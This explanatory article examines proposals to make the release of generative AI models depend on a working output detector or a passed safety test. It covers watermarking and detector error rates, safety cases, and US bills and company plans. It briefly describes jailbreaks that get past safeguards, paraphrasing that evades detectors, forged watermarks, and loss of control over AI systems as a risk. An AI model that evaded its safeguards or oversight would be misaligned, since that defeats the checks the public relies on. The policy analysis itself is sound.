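# Making the release of generative AI models depend on a working detector or a passed safety test

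## What it means to make release depend on a test

A generative AI model learns patterns from large collections of text, images, sound or video and produces new material of the same kind. ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes pictures, run on such models. A developer releases a model by making it available to anyone outside its organisation. A release gate is a rule that forbids release until the developer has met a stated condition. Since 2023 researchers and lawmakers have proposed several release gates, but they disagree about what a developer should have to prove, and to whom.

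Most of the proposals would make release depend on either a working detector or a passed safety test. A detector is a tool that estimates whether a text, image, recording or video came from an AI model. Experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, proposed requiring one in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023), and Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued for it again a few months later in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. A safety test evaluates, before release, the harm a model could do or help someone do, or how well its safeguards hold. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe a version in which a developer needs a government licence to deploy a highly capable model widely, and gets it by showing that it has complied with a set of safety standards.

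### Two kinds of proof

A detector estimates whether a particular model produced an item. The tool Knott and colleagues have in mind would give a probability for a short text, mark suspect passages in a long one, and perhaps give no result for a very short one. It would not assess whether the item is true, lawful or dangerous. Knott and colleagues argue that people need to know where a text came from because they judge human and machine work differently. A teacher, for example, reads an essay to find out how much the student has learned, and a machine's essay can't show that, however good it is.

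A safety test evaluates the model, and Anderljung and colleagues divide that evaluation into two parts. The first covers which dangerous capabilities the model has, such as designing a biochemical weapon or persuading someone to commit a crime. The second covers how controllable the model is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends, even when someone is trying to trick it. Anderljung and colleagues add that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be otherwise. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that can recite them adds little risk.

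A model can meet a detector requirement and fail a safety test, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot puts a perfect watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a matching detector can find, into every paragraph it writes. It could still guide a user through making a pathogen, and nobody would run the detector on the text because the user would have no reason to publish it. An image generator with no dangerous knowledge could produce fake photographs that no tool can tell from real ones. A detector requirement also gives the public a tool that people keep using, though it may stop working as evasion improves, while a safety test produces a record of how the model behaved for its testers.

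### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI systems into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release matter most for rules that make release depend on a test.

In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps and checks for problems between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months, smallest first. In a partner-only release, only chosen organisations get access. Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to a consortium of technology companies in April 2026, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). In a public service, anyone can send requests to the model, but it stays on servers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer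 publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

One model can be released in several of these forms. Less than three months after the Mythos Preview release, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and vetted organisations get Mythos. So a gate has to specify which users and which safeguards the proof covers, as well as which model.

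A developer can withdraw a model after any form of release except open weights. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, in a post that the software developer Willison (2026) copied to his blog. Withdrawing a model stops further use but does not undo harm that users have already done with it.

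Microsoft had the opposite experience in April 2024. Its researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this as a problem with open weights in general. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies on private machines or make their owners install a fix. Staged release helps only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted service, meaning to publish the weights afterwards,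 but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

A reversible release can be more dangerous than an irreversible one. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from practical access. People without expensive hardware may be unable to run a very large open-weight model, while a malicious user with few technical skills can use a closed model through a simple chat window.

### The parts of a gate

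Every release gate has five parts: a claim that the developer must show to be true, a test of that claim, a pass mark, a judge, and a consequence if the model fails. Many disputes about gates arise because somebody has left one of these parts vague.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for the most capable models, modeled on American aircraft certification. The regulator writes a list of specific requirements for deployment. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one and runs them after training. Someone then verifies the results and checks them against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out the legal conditions of use. The developer may not deploy the model without this approval. According to the proposal, no one yet knows how to write a list that is both specific and complete, or how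 to design experiments that reliably demonstrate each item on it.

A gate can also fail because it tests the wrong claim. *Certified Safe* recounts how the American company S.E. Massengill began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, in 1937. The medicine had passed the company's laboratory checks for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

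The pass mark may be a number or a verbal standard. A law could require a detector to catch a fixed share of AI-made items, though Knott and colleagues would leave the acceptable level of error to those who interpret the law, because the technology and the ways of evading detection both change. A bill that the New York State Assembly took up in 2025 forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, that a model causes or materially enables through certain weapons or crimes. The bill did not specify how large a chance of such harm is unreasonable.

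That bill also shows why it matters who decides whether a model passes. The developer made that decision itself, without an official's approval, and the state's attorney general could go to court afterwards for a penalty or an injunction. Under a licence, by contrast, the developer has to persuade someone else first. Companies can also set up their own approval bodies. At Microsoft, a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. But nothing physically stopped an untested model from going out, and the WizardLM team released one by accident. The team explained, in a post that Android Authority reproduced, that it had last released a model months earlier and did not know the new process.

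The harshest consequence of failure is a ban on release. A gate may instead let the developer repair the model and try again, or release it to fewer people. Limiting who receives the model is a weak restriction for open weights, because recipients can pass the file on.

The law must also define release. The amended 2026 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it. This includes release only to partners, but not access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The 2025 bill also counted the developer's own use, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

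### Rules before release and rules after it

Three other kinds of rule resemble gates and often appear in the same laws.

A duty to publish requires a developer to disclose test results but doesn't make release depend on them. The amended RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or at the moment of deployment. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the legislature dropped the 2025 ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. The new text contains no pass mark, so a developer could publish alarming results and release the model the same day without breaching the duty to publish. However, the attorney general can seek a penalty, up to one million dollars for a first violation, from a large developer that fails to comply with its own published safety framework.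 If a developer has written a pass mark into that framework, the attorney general can enforce it, though the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

A duty to report incidents applies once something has gone wrong. Under the same act, a developer has 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Liability comes later, when a court decides whether the developer must pay for harm. The prospect of paying can make a developer more careful beforehand, but only if a court can trace the harm to someone, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible for an open-weight model that somebody else has modified.

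Requiring a test before release can prevent a harm altogether, but only if the test catches it, and it delays harmless models while they are tested. Rules applied after release can draw on evidence of what went wrong in practice, but the harm has to happen first. Anderljung and colleagues favour preparing for licences but would limit them to the highest-risk activities. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

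### Counting a detector's mistakes

Any pass mark for a detector needs at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items it flags.

Suppose students wrote 900 of 1,000 essays and a model wrote the other 100. A detector flags 90 of the model's 100 essays, a detection rate of 90%, and 9 of the students' 900, a false positive rate of 1%. Of the 99 essays it flags, 90 are the model's, so a teacher who trusts a flag is right about 91% of the time. Flags become less reliable when AI-written essays are rarer, even if the detector's two rates stay the same. If the model wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 9 of those and about 10 of the students' 990, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

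Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate means much alone, because a tool can detect 100% of cases by flagging everything or avoid false positives by flagging nothing. Most detectors produce a score, and setting the cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other. A law that set only a required detection rate would therefore be easy to satisfy with a useless tool.

The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor what users ask a model and what the model replies, and block harmful uses. A classifier's false positives are harmless requests that it blocks, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. Safety classifiers can be confused with content detectors because they also detect something, but what they detect is misuse, not who or what made an item. Bengio and colleagues discuss input and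 output filters in the same chapter as watermarks and content detectors, since all are technical safeguards. A classifier acts while someone is using the model, normally on the developer's own service, whereas a content detector examines an item afterwards, wherever it has ended up. Evidence that a classifier works can help a model pass a safety test, but it cannot satisfy a rule that requires a content detector.

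### Four positions

Supporters of a detector requirement think developers should not release a generative model to the public until they have shown that a tool can reliably recognise its output. Supporters of a safety-test requirement would block the release of the most capable models until someone, usually a regulator, accepts evidence that they are safe enough. A third group, which includes many leading developers, would tie safeguards and access to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protection. Opponents of requiring proof before release think that the available tests are too unreliable, or the harm to research and competition too great, to justify holding models back. They would rely on published results, incident reports and liability instead.

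## The case for requiring a working detector

The fullest case for a detector requirement comes from a group of researchers who worked together at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), including the well-known computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. A developer would have to demonstrate a detector before releasing a model, then let anyone use the detector for free. In July 2023, GPAI proposed the rule for foundation models (large general-purpose models) that advance the state of the art. By October, Knott and colleagues had widened it to any foundation model intended for public use.

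GPAI found a precedent in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. During the release, OpenAI and outside partners studied whether people or classifiers could recognise the model's text. People did badly. Purpose-built classifiers did better, with about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but their accuracy fell as low as 74% on versions of the full model customised for a particular subject. OpenAI never made a detector a condition of release, and its researchers were unsure that detection would remain feasible as models improved. GPAI nevertheless argues that the detection results implicitly supported the decision to publish the full model. It wants such a formal process restored, since OpenAI documented nothing comparable for GPT-3 or GPT-4.

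### From the reader's need to the developer's duty

The argument starts with the people who receive content, who may want to know how it was made. An employer reading a contractor's report may want to know how much of the work the contractor did. A patient may want to know how carefully a doctor checked a page of written advice, because models make errors and people rely on them too readily. GPAI's experts had argued for a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something. In October Knott and colleagues added a more pragmatic argument, based on food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for particular products their need is strong enough to justify making the producer pay for a label. This argument is easier to accept but fits the proposed rule less well, because it supports detectors where somebody has a specific need, while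 the rule covers every public foundation model.

Disclosure rules don't reliably tell readers which text is AI-generated. A law can require a chatbot to identify itself, but a user can copy its answer into an essay or a post without the label. A law can also require the user to disclose the source, but the user may not comply. Readers can't rely on their own judgement either. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) describes human detection of synthetic content as increasingly unreliable.

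So readers need a tool, but one that examines only the content will probably get worse. It relies on patterns that distinguish machine output from human output, and generators improve partly by losing those patterns. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, add that a developer can train a new generator to remove any difference that a detector has found. Their claim is about the trend, so outsiders may still build a good detector now and then, and they concede that some recent outside detectors of images from Stable Diffusion were impressively reliable.

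If content alone is not enough to detect AI output reliably, the developer has to help, either by watermarking the model's output or by keeping a private log of everything the model produces and searching it for matches. This is why Knott and colleagues place the duty on the developer. Their 2024 paper adds that only the developer can see the prompts, so only the developer can tell whether the model wrote an essay from scratch or tidied up one that a student had written.

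A law could require developers to run a detector from the day they release a model, and fine those who don't, without making release depend on it. The best reason to demand proof of a working detector before release is that a developer can't add a watermark to text it has already given to users, or search a log it never kept. *Human, or human-like?*, a summary the group published in December 2023, points out that content goes on influencing people for as long as it exists.

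Competition gives developers a reason not to act alone. The 2024 paper cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had built a detector for ChatGPT's text, "99.9% effective" on long enough passages, and had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported detection and a rival did not. Knott and colleagues take the report, if true, as evidence that companies can build reliable detectors and that a rule must apply to all of them. The survey is good evidence for a common rule. The 99.9% figure is weaker evidence that reliable detectors can be built, because Knott and colleagues give no false positive rate and no result for reworded text.

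### How the rule would work

The rule would apply to the developers of foundation models but not to the many companies that build products on them, since the original model's detector should still recognise those products' output. It would exempt simple tools such as spelling checkers and models whose output stays within one client company, but it would cover private models whose output is meant for the public. Where a threshold is needed, Knott and colleagues would base it on how realistic the output is, because a threshold based on a model's complexity would miss small models distilled from large ones.

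Knott and colleagues want the law to require "a reliable detection mechanism" without specifying a method. In 2023 several large companies promised the White House that they would watermark AI-generated sound and pictures. The researchers welcomed the promise but objected that it left out text and committed the companies to a particular technique. A company could keep such a promise with a watermark that anyone can remove, whereas a rule about detection would make it responsible for the result. Methods also become outdated quickly. The European Commission says its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which sets out methods developers can adopt to comply with EU law, will need periodic updates, even though its drafters tried to make it last.

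A reader who finds a suspicious article doesn't know which model might have written it, so someone has to pool the detectors in one tool. Knott and colleagues think the tool could focus on the most popular generators, because a few systems are likely to dominate the market at any time. They suggest that a company, a non-profit organisation, an international regulator or the developers themselves could run it. But the detectors would be hard to combine. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found that no method for text could meet the EU's interoperability requirement unless providers agreed with one another and with regulators.

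Pooling detectors also increases false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-made items, and their errors are independent, a tool that reports a flag from any of them will wrongly flag nearly 10% of those items. The public could therefore end up with a poor tool even if every developer's detector passed its own test.

The detector has to be reliable "in the current adversarial context", which means against the evasion methods in use at the time. In 2023 Knott and colleagues worried most about software that paraphrases text, which logging appeared to resist better than watermarking did. A developer could demonstrate reliability alone or with others, for instance through an agreement with paraphrasing services to track where their source material came from. The group expects each new detector to provoke new attacks and does not promise a perfect one.

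Their one principle for the test is that the sample must contain both AI-made and human-made items that the detector did not see in training. This stops a developer from reporting a score on examples the detector has in effect memorised. The principle doesn't specify the items' length, language or amount of editing, and the GPT-2 figures show how much these choices matter.

On cost, the group thinks developers could earn money from advertising on the free tool, small companies could build on open-source detectors, and governments could pay for research. Developers would also benefit because models get worse when trained indiscriminately on AI-generated material, and a detector helps keep that material out. GPAI would allow limits on how often someone can query the tool, to hinder people practising evasion.

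### Open models

The rule is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because a user who runs one on a private machine can remove any code that supports detection. Logging does not work on private machines, because the developer never sees the output.

In 2023 Knott and colleagues hoped to extend support for detection to open models through the few well-known originals from which most derive. If those originals complied at first release and their licences required later versions to comply, the derived models would support detection too. Developers might also disguise the compliance code to make it hard to remove. Enforcement agencies would notice any open model with many users, though Knott and colleagues accepted that state-sponsored groups would ignore the law.

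Bengio was less hopeful when he testified to American senators that July. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he warned that not everyone would obey a watermarking law and that anyone could cheaply retrain a published model to act as a troll. As an immediate remedy, he proposed that developers stop releasing such large models openly. By 2024 the whole group had moved to that view, and Knott and colleagues recommended regulation to prevent developers from publishing the weights of the most capable new models, known as frontier models. For these models, the proposal to require a detector had become a case for prohibiting one form of release.

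### A gate without a pass mark

The two 2023 texts leave legislators to set acceptable error rates and decide which body would judge a developer's demonstration. They also raise, but do not settle, whether the rule should apply to models already in use and to models posted to public code repositories such as GitHub or Hugging Face. GPAI also leaves open whether small companies, universities and government laboratories would have to comply. EU lawmakers later had to decide how their own marking and detection duty would apply to existing models, and gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

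The biggest problem is that the phrase "reliable in the current adversarial context" sets no pass mark. Suppose a developer shows a regulator a detector that catches 95% of its model's long passages, but only 60% after a paraphrasing program has reworded them, and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. One official applying that phrase might approve the model because no available detector does better, while another might refuse because the detector misses 40% of the reworded passages.

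The two officials disagree about whether the standard is relative or absolute. If it is relative, a developer passes by matching the best detectors of the day, however poor they are, so the requirement stops blocking releases just when detection fails. If it is absolute, a successful new attack could halt every new release while older models, which are no easier to detect, stay on the market. The 2024 paper is closer to the relative reading. Knott and colleagues expect that evaders will sometimes outdo detectors, and they approve of the EU's AI Act for requiring detection only as far as it is technically feasible.

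Laws often use words such as "reliable" and leave a regulator to define them, so the lack of a definition doesn't defeat the proposal. In 2024 the group expected a technical standard to supply the definition in the EU, after discussion between agencies and developers. It considered false positives the more serious error because they can damage an innocent writer's reputation. It said the main aim should be to keep them low and to check that they don't fall more heavily on some demographic groups than on others, which is useful guidance for whoever writes the standard. Until a standard exists, an official could reject a developer who brings no detector, but would have no principled way to decide a close case.

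Leavy, Knott and Pedreschi restated the release condition in January 2025, in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, again without giving a figure for how reliable a detector must be. As evidence that detectors were improving, they cited a tool for American political images with a reported accuracy of around 90%, and a Google DeepMind watermark for text with detection rates as high as 95%. They did not say whether either would be good enough to allow a model's release.

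### Who would have to use the detectors

In their 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues assume that reliable detectors exist and ask who should have to run them. They expect schools, universities and many companies to adopt detectors voluntarily, because their reputations depend on knowing who did the work. A flag would lead to a conversation in which a teacher, for example, might check that a student understood the essay.

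Social media companies have less to gain from checking, so the group would require them by law to scan everything that users post. They would label AI-generated items, remove networks of accounts that spread such material for a single purpose, and demote users who post it in bulk to attract advertising. Newspapers and broadcasters would have at least a moral duty to check what they publish and label anything AI-generated. For search engines, the group mainly recommends that regulators monitor whether competition gives them enough incentive to check. When no reliable detector is available, media companies should tell their users so, because otherwise people will assume that a human made any unlabelled item.

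These duties make the pass mark more important. A teacher can hear a student out after a false alarm, but a platform that scans millions of posts would automatically mislabel many people's work. The group argues that moderation may infringe free expression less when a person merely posts what a machine wrote, but that argument doesn't apply to people whose own writing the detector mistakes for a machine's.

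### The claim of influence

The group says its proposal shaped European law, and has made the claim more strongly over time. In October 2023, Knott and colleagues wrote that the European Parliament had made "some reference" to the proposal in its amendments to the AI Act, and asked for more precise wording. By January 2025, Leavy, Knott and Pedreschi were saying that the Act had incorporated their argument in Article 50(2), which requires providers to make AI output detectable.

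Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, before the GPAI report came out in July, so any influence on them must have come through earlier drafts or conversations. Article 50(2) puts the duty on providers and names an objective, as the group wanted, but it does not make release depend on a demonstration. The link to the Code of Practice is easier to establish. Pedreschi was vice-chair of the working group on providers' duties, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. After the final version of the Code appeared in June 2026, he said that he and his colleagues were also working with lawmakers in California.

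### Objections

In *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Paul Friedl attacks the premise that the Code and the proposal share. He argues that fake videos, scams and floods of low-grade text are different problems that need different responses, and that a uniform technical duty on AI providers treats them as one. The food-labelling argument is open to the same objection, since it derives a general rule from particular needs.

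Friedl also objects to free public access, because the more people can use a detector, the more easily an evader can test altered content against it until something gets through. The Code lets providers restrict access for some text watermarks, but its default for photographs, video and audio is a free public tool, and he thinks determined deceivers have the most to gain with those media. GPAI's limits on queries would slow evaders down, though they could get around the limits by using many accounts. Restricting the tool to vetted users would protect it better, but ordinary readers would lose the access that the proposal was meant to give them.

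The European Commission's study of text also found that marks which survive heavy editing can be forged. Someone could rewrite a harmless passage into a malicious one that still carries the provider's mark. Marks that resist forgery are easy to remove. A test that counted only missed items and false alarms on ordinary human writing would not reveal whether a mark can be forged.

Friedl's remaining objection is to placing the duty on developers alone. Malicious users can remove a mark or choose a model that never adds one. The only remedy may then be a tool that examines the content itself, and the group expects such tools to become less effective. Platforms could build them as readily as developers could, and India's rules already put the duty on intermediaries. Friedl still thinks large developers should share the work, because they know their own models' telltale signs best.

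## The case for requiring a passed safety test

Supporters of a safety-test requirement argue that developers should have to show a model is safe before they release it, because they know more about it than anyone else does. An opinion piece in The Hill called this taking on "the burden of proof". Such a rule keeps a model unreleased while its safety is in doubt, whereas without one an official or an injured person has to show that a product is dangerous.

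Anderljung and colleagues set out the argument in 2023. A new model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect, and users may be the first to notice them. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, because users keep looking for ways around them. Capabilities also spread quickly through published weights, theft or imitation. All three problems are easier to handle before release than after. Anderljung and colleagues welcomed industry self-regulation as a first step, but thought governments would have to set and enforce standards.

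### Why not wait for harm

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) singles out four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose them because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and advanced models could plausibly enable it soon. To show how fast such abilities arrive, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that models could barely write code a few years ago, but in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

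Penalties after a catastrophe come too late for its victims. Khan (2026) accepts a mix of disclosure and liability for most risks but finds it weak for the worst ones, because a court judgment does not undo a biological attack. The argument appears in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on an OpenAI plan of the same name.

Liability also deters only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. If the release would earn it $1 billion, liability gives it little reason to wait.

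Competition discourages developers from testing for long, just as it discourages any one of them from offering a detector when the others don't. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that competitive pressure will grow as AI speeds up its own development, and it opposes letting any one company decide how fast the technology advances. A common rule would ease that pressure only among the developers it binds.

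Developers' superior knowledge of their models is a less straightforward argument for prior approval. The requirement would make them hand over evidence they might otherwise withhold, but someone in government must then be able to judge it. Khan points out that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods, and people who know how to use them. A regulator in that position could approve a dangerous model or hold up a harmless one. Tests can also miss a capability, so a failed test justifies refusing a model more strongly than a passed test justifies approving one.

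### The comparison with medicines

The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 led Congress to require drug makers, from 1938, to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine. In 1962 Congress also required proof that the medicine works. Supporters of prior approval want a similar change for AI.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares advanced models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used. He wants third parties to test the most powerful models, including Anthropic's own, for the four risks in the company's framework, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. His main example is the Federal Aviation Administration.

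His three comparisons involve different rules. An American drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate for a new design. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator can order a recall afterwards. Cars are therefore a precedent for binding safety standards but not for approval before release.

Amodei has doubts about regulation because regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Amodei thinks binding rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers, but he now considers the risks clear enough to regulate.

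Speed is another difficulty. Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, partly because the agencies assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. In the same essay, he calls for testing AI itself and for faster approval of medicines that AI helps to discover. He considers these positions consistent because he expects regulation of AI's uses to hold back benefits and too little regulation of the models to let dangers through. But by his account, models took only four years to go from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, so a review as slow as a drug's would end after the model was obsolete.

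A drug trial also has a narrower scope, because it tests a fixed dose on patients with a particular disease and researchers record the outcomes. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, some users will try to misuse it, and researchers can't cause a catastrophe in order to study it. An AI regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence and on an argument connecting that evidence to the danger.

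### Safety cases

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator must write it, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model as a public chat service and claims that the service will not significantly raise the chance of someone making a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and cite tests in which specialists tried hard to draw that knowledge out. If the tests show that the model has the knowledge, the developer could argue instead that its safeguards will stop users from getting at it. It would then need evidence about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get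 past a model's safeguards, and about how quickly it can spot and suspend an abusive account.

The regulator looks for gaps by asking whether the specialists had enough time, whether they tested the version that the public will get, and whether a user could split a forbidden question into several harmless ones. If the developer later wanted to publish the weights, it could no longer base its argument on safeguards, because users could remove them.

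With a fixed test, the regulator sets the same questions and pass mark for every developer, so the results are easy to compare and hard to dispute. But developers can train a model to do well on a test they know, and a danger that nobody thought to include doesn't affect the score. A safety case can address an unfamiliar danger, but the decision then depends much more on the reviewer's judgement.

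A safety case also depends on honest work by its writers, who usually want the system to be approved. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans both include parts of the idea. OpenAI would require developers to explain why any remaining risks are appropriately managed. Anthropic would require them to publish a risk report at least every six months, with enough of their reasoning for a reader to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Neither plan would require a regulator to accept that reasoning before a model is released.

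### What the main proposals would require

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans in June 2026, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House that July. OpenAI's plan gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

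| Proposal | Who tests | What the developer must show | Who can refuse release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | That it is taking part and has handed over the materials requested | Nobody on the strength of a test result | Bill, not law |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | No required result; it must publish CAISI's findings and its response | Nobody | Company proposal |
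| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | That its models, with safeguards, pose no significant risk of catastrophe | An agency or a court, after a listed violation | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer; for the largest, also a licensed outside organisation | For the largest, that safeguards keep catastrophic risk below expected benefits | Nobody routinely; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Bill, not law |

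None of the four would make a developer persuade an official before each release, as a licence would.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest in form to requiring a passed test. It bans a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. The developer must hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. The department would test the model against jailbreaks at least as strong as those it expects in the real world, then send the developer a report. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release the model after receiving an alarming report.

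The bill's definitions would not provide a usable pass mark either. Under them, a system is out of control if it acts against its instructions, which could include an ordinary software fault. The programme's main purpose is to give Congress evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements.

OpenAI's plan requires an evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to protect the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from each one. Khan accepts that there is value in keeping a government censor out of release decisions, but objects that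 the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead. This would be a modest change, and the evaluation would still be closer to advice than to a condition of release, because CAISI could not refuse one.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model but would not require it to approve one. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. The organisation would report at least every six months and could recommend corrections. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

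The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding each time. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer instead, so this arrangement favours release when the evidence is thin. The developer may also publish a model's test results at the moment of release, so the Secretary might not see them until that day.

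The Act's standard compares expected benefits with catastrophic risk, so it could allow more risk from a model that promised great benefits than from a less useful one. If Congress passed the Act, states that wanted a stricter rule could not require outside certification against catastrophic risk before a model's release.

Anthropic's framework is harder to classify because it offers lawmakers a range of options. An agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not completed its reports, if the outside evaluator lacked independence or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, the agency would have to ask a court to act. Under another, it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. These limits guard against political abuse, but a lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds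 to intervene. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random.

Khan questions the need for private evaluators, whom the developers would usually pay. There are only about five leading developers, so government staff could test the models themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI speeds up its own development. A law could require tests for both, but researchers would first have to develop them.

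Congress has moved slowly. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026 and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Speaker of the House signalled that his chamber would not act before the November elections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the House bill as pending in committee. Members were still publishing outlines late in the year, and on 19 November the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released one for a bipartisan safety law.

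### Dangers before release

A requirement that applies only at release does not protect against a model that someone steals beforehand or that causes harm inside the company that built it. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues for intervening earlier. An article in Lawfare recommends regulating development, deployment and use together, as governments do with most safety-critical technologies.

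The two American bills go some way towards this. The FRONTIER Act's assessments and emergency orders cover a developer's internal use of its models. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer's duty to take part in testing begins when it takes steps to start training a model, but the ban applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody.

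## The case for matching safeguards to capability

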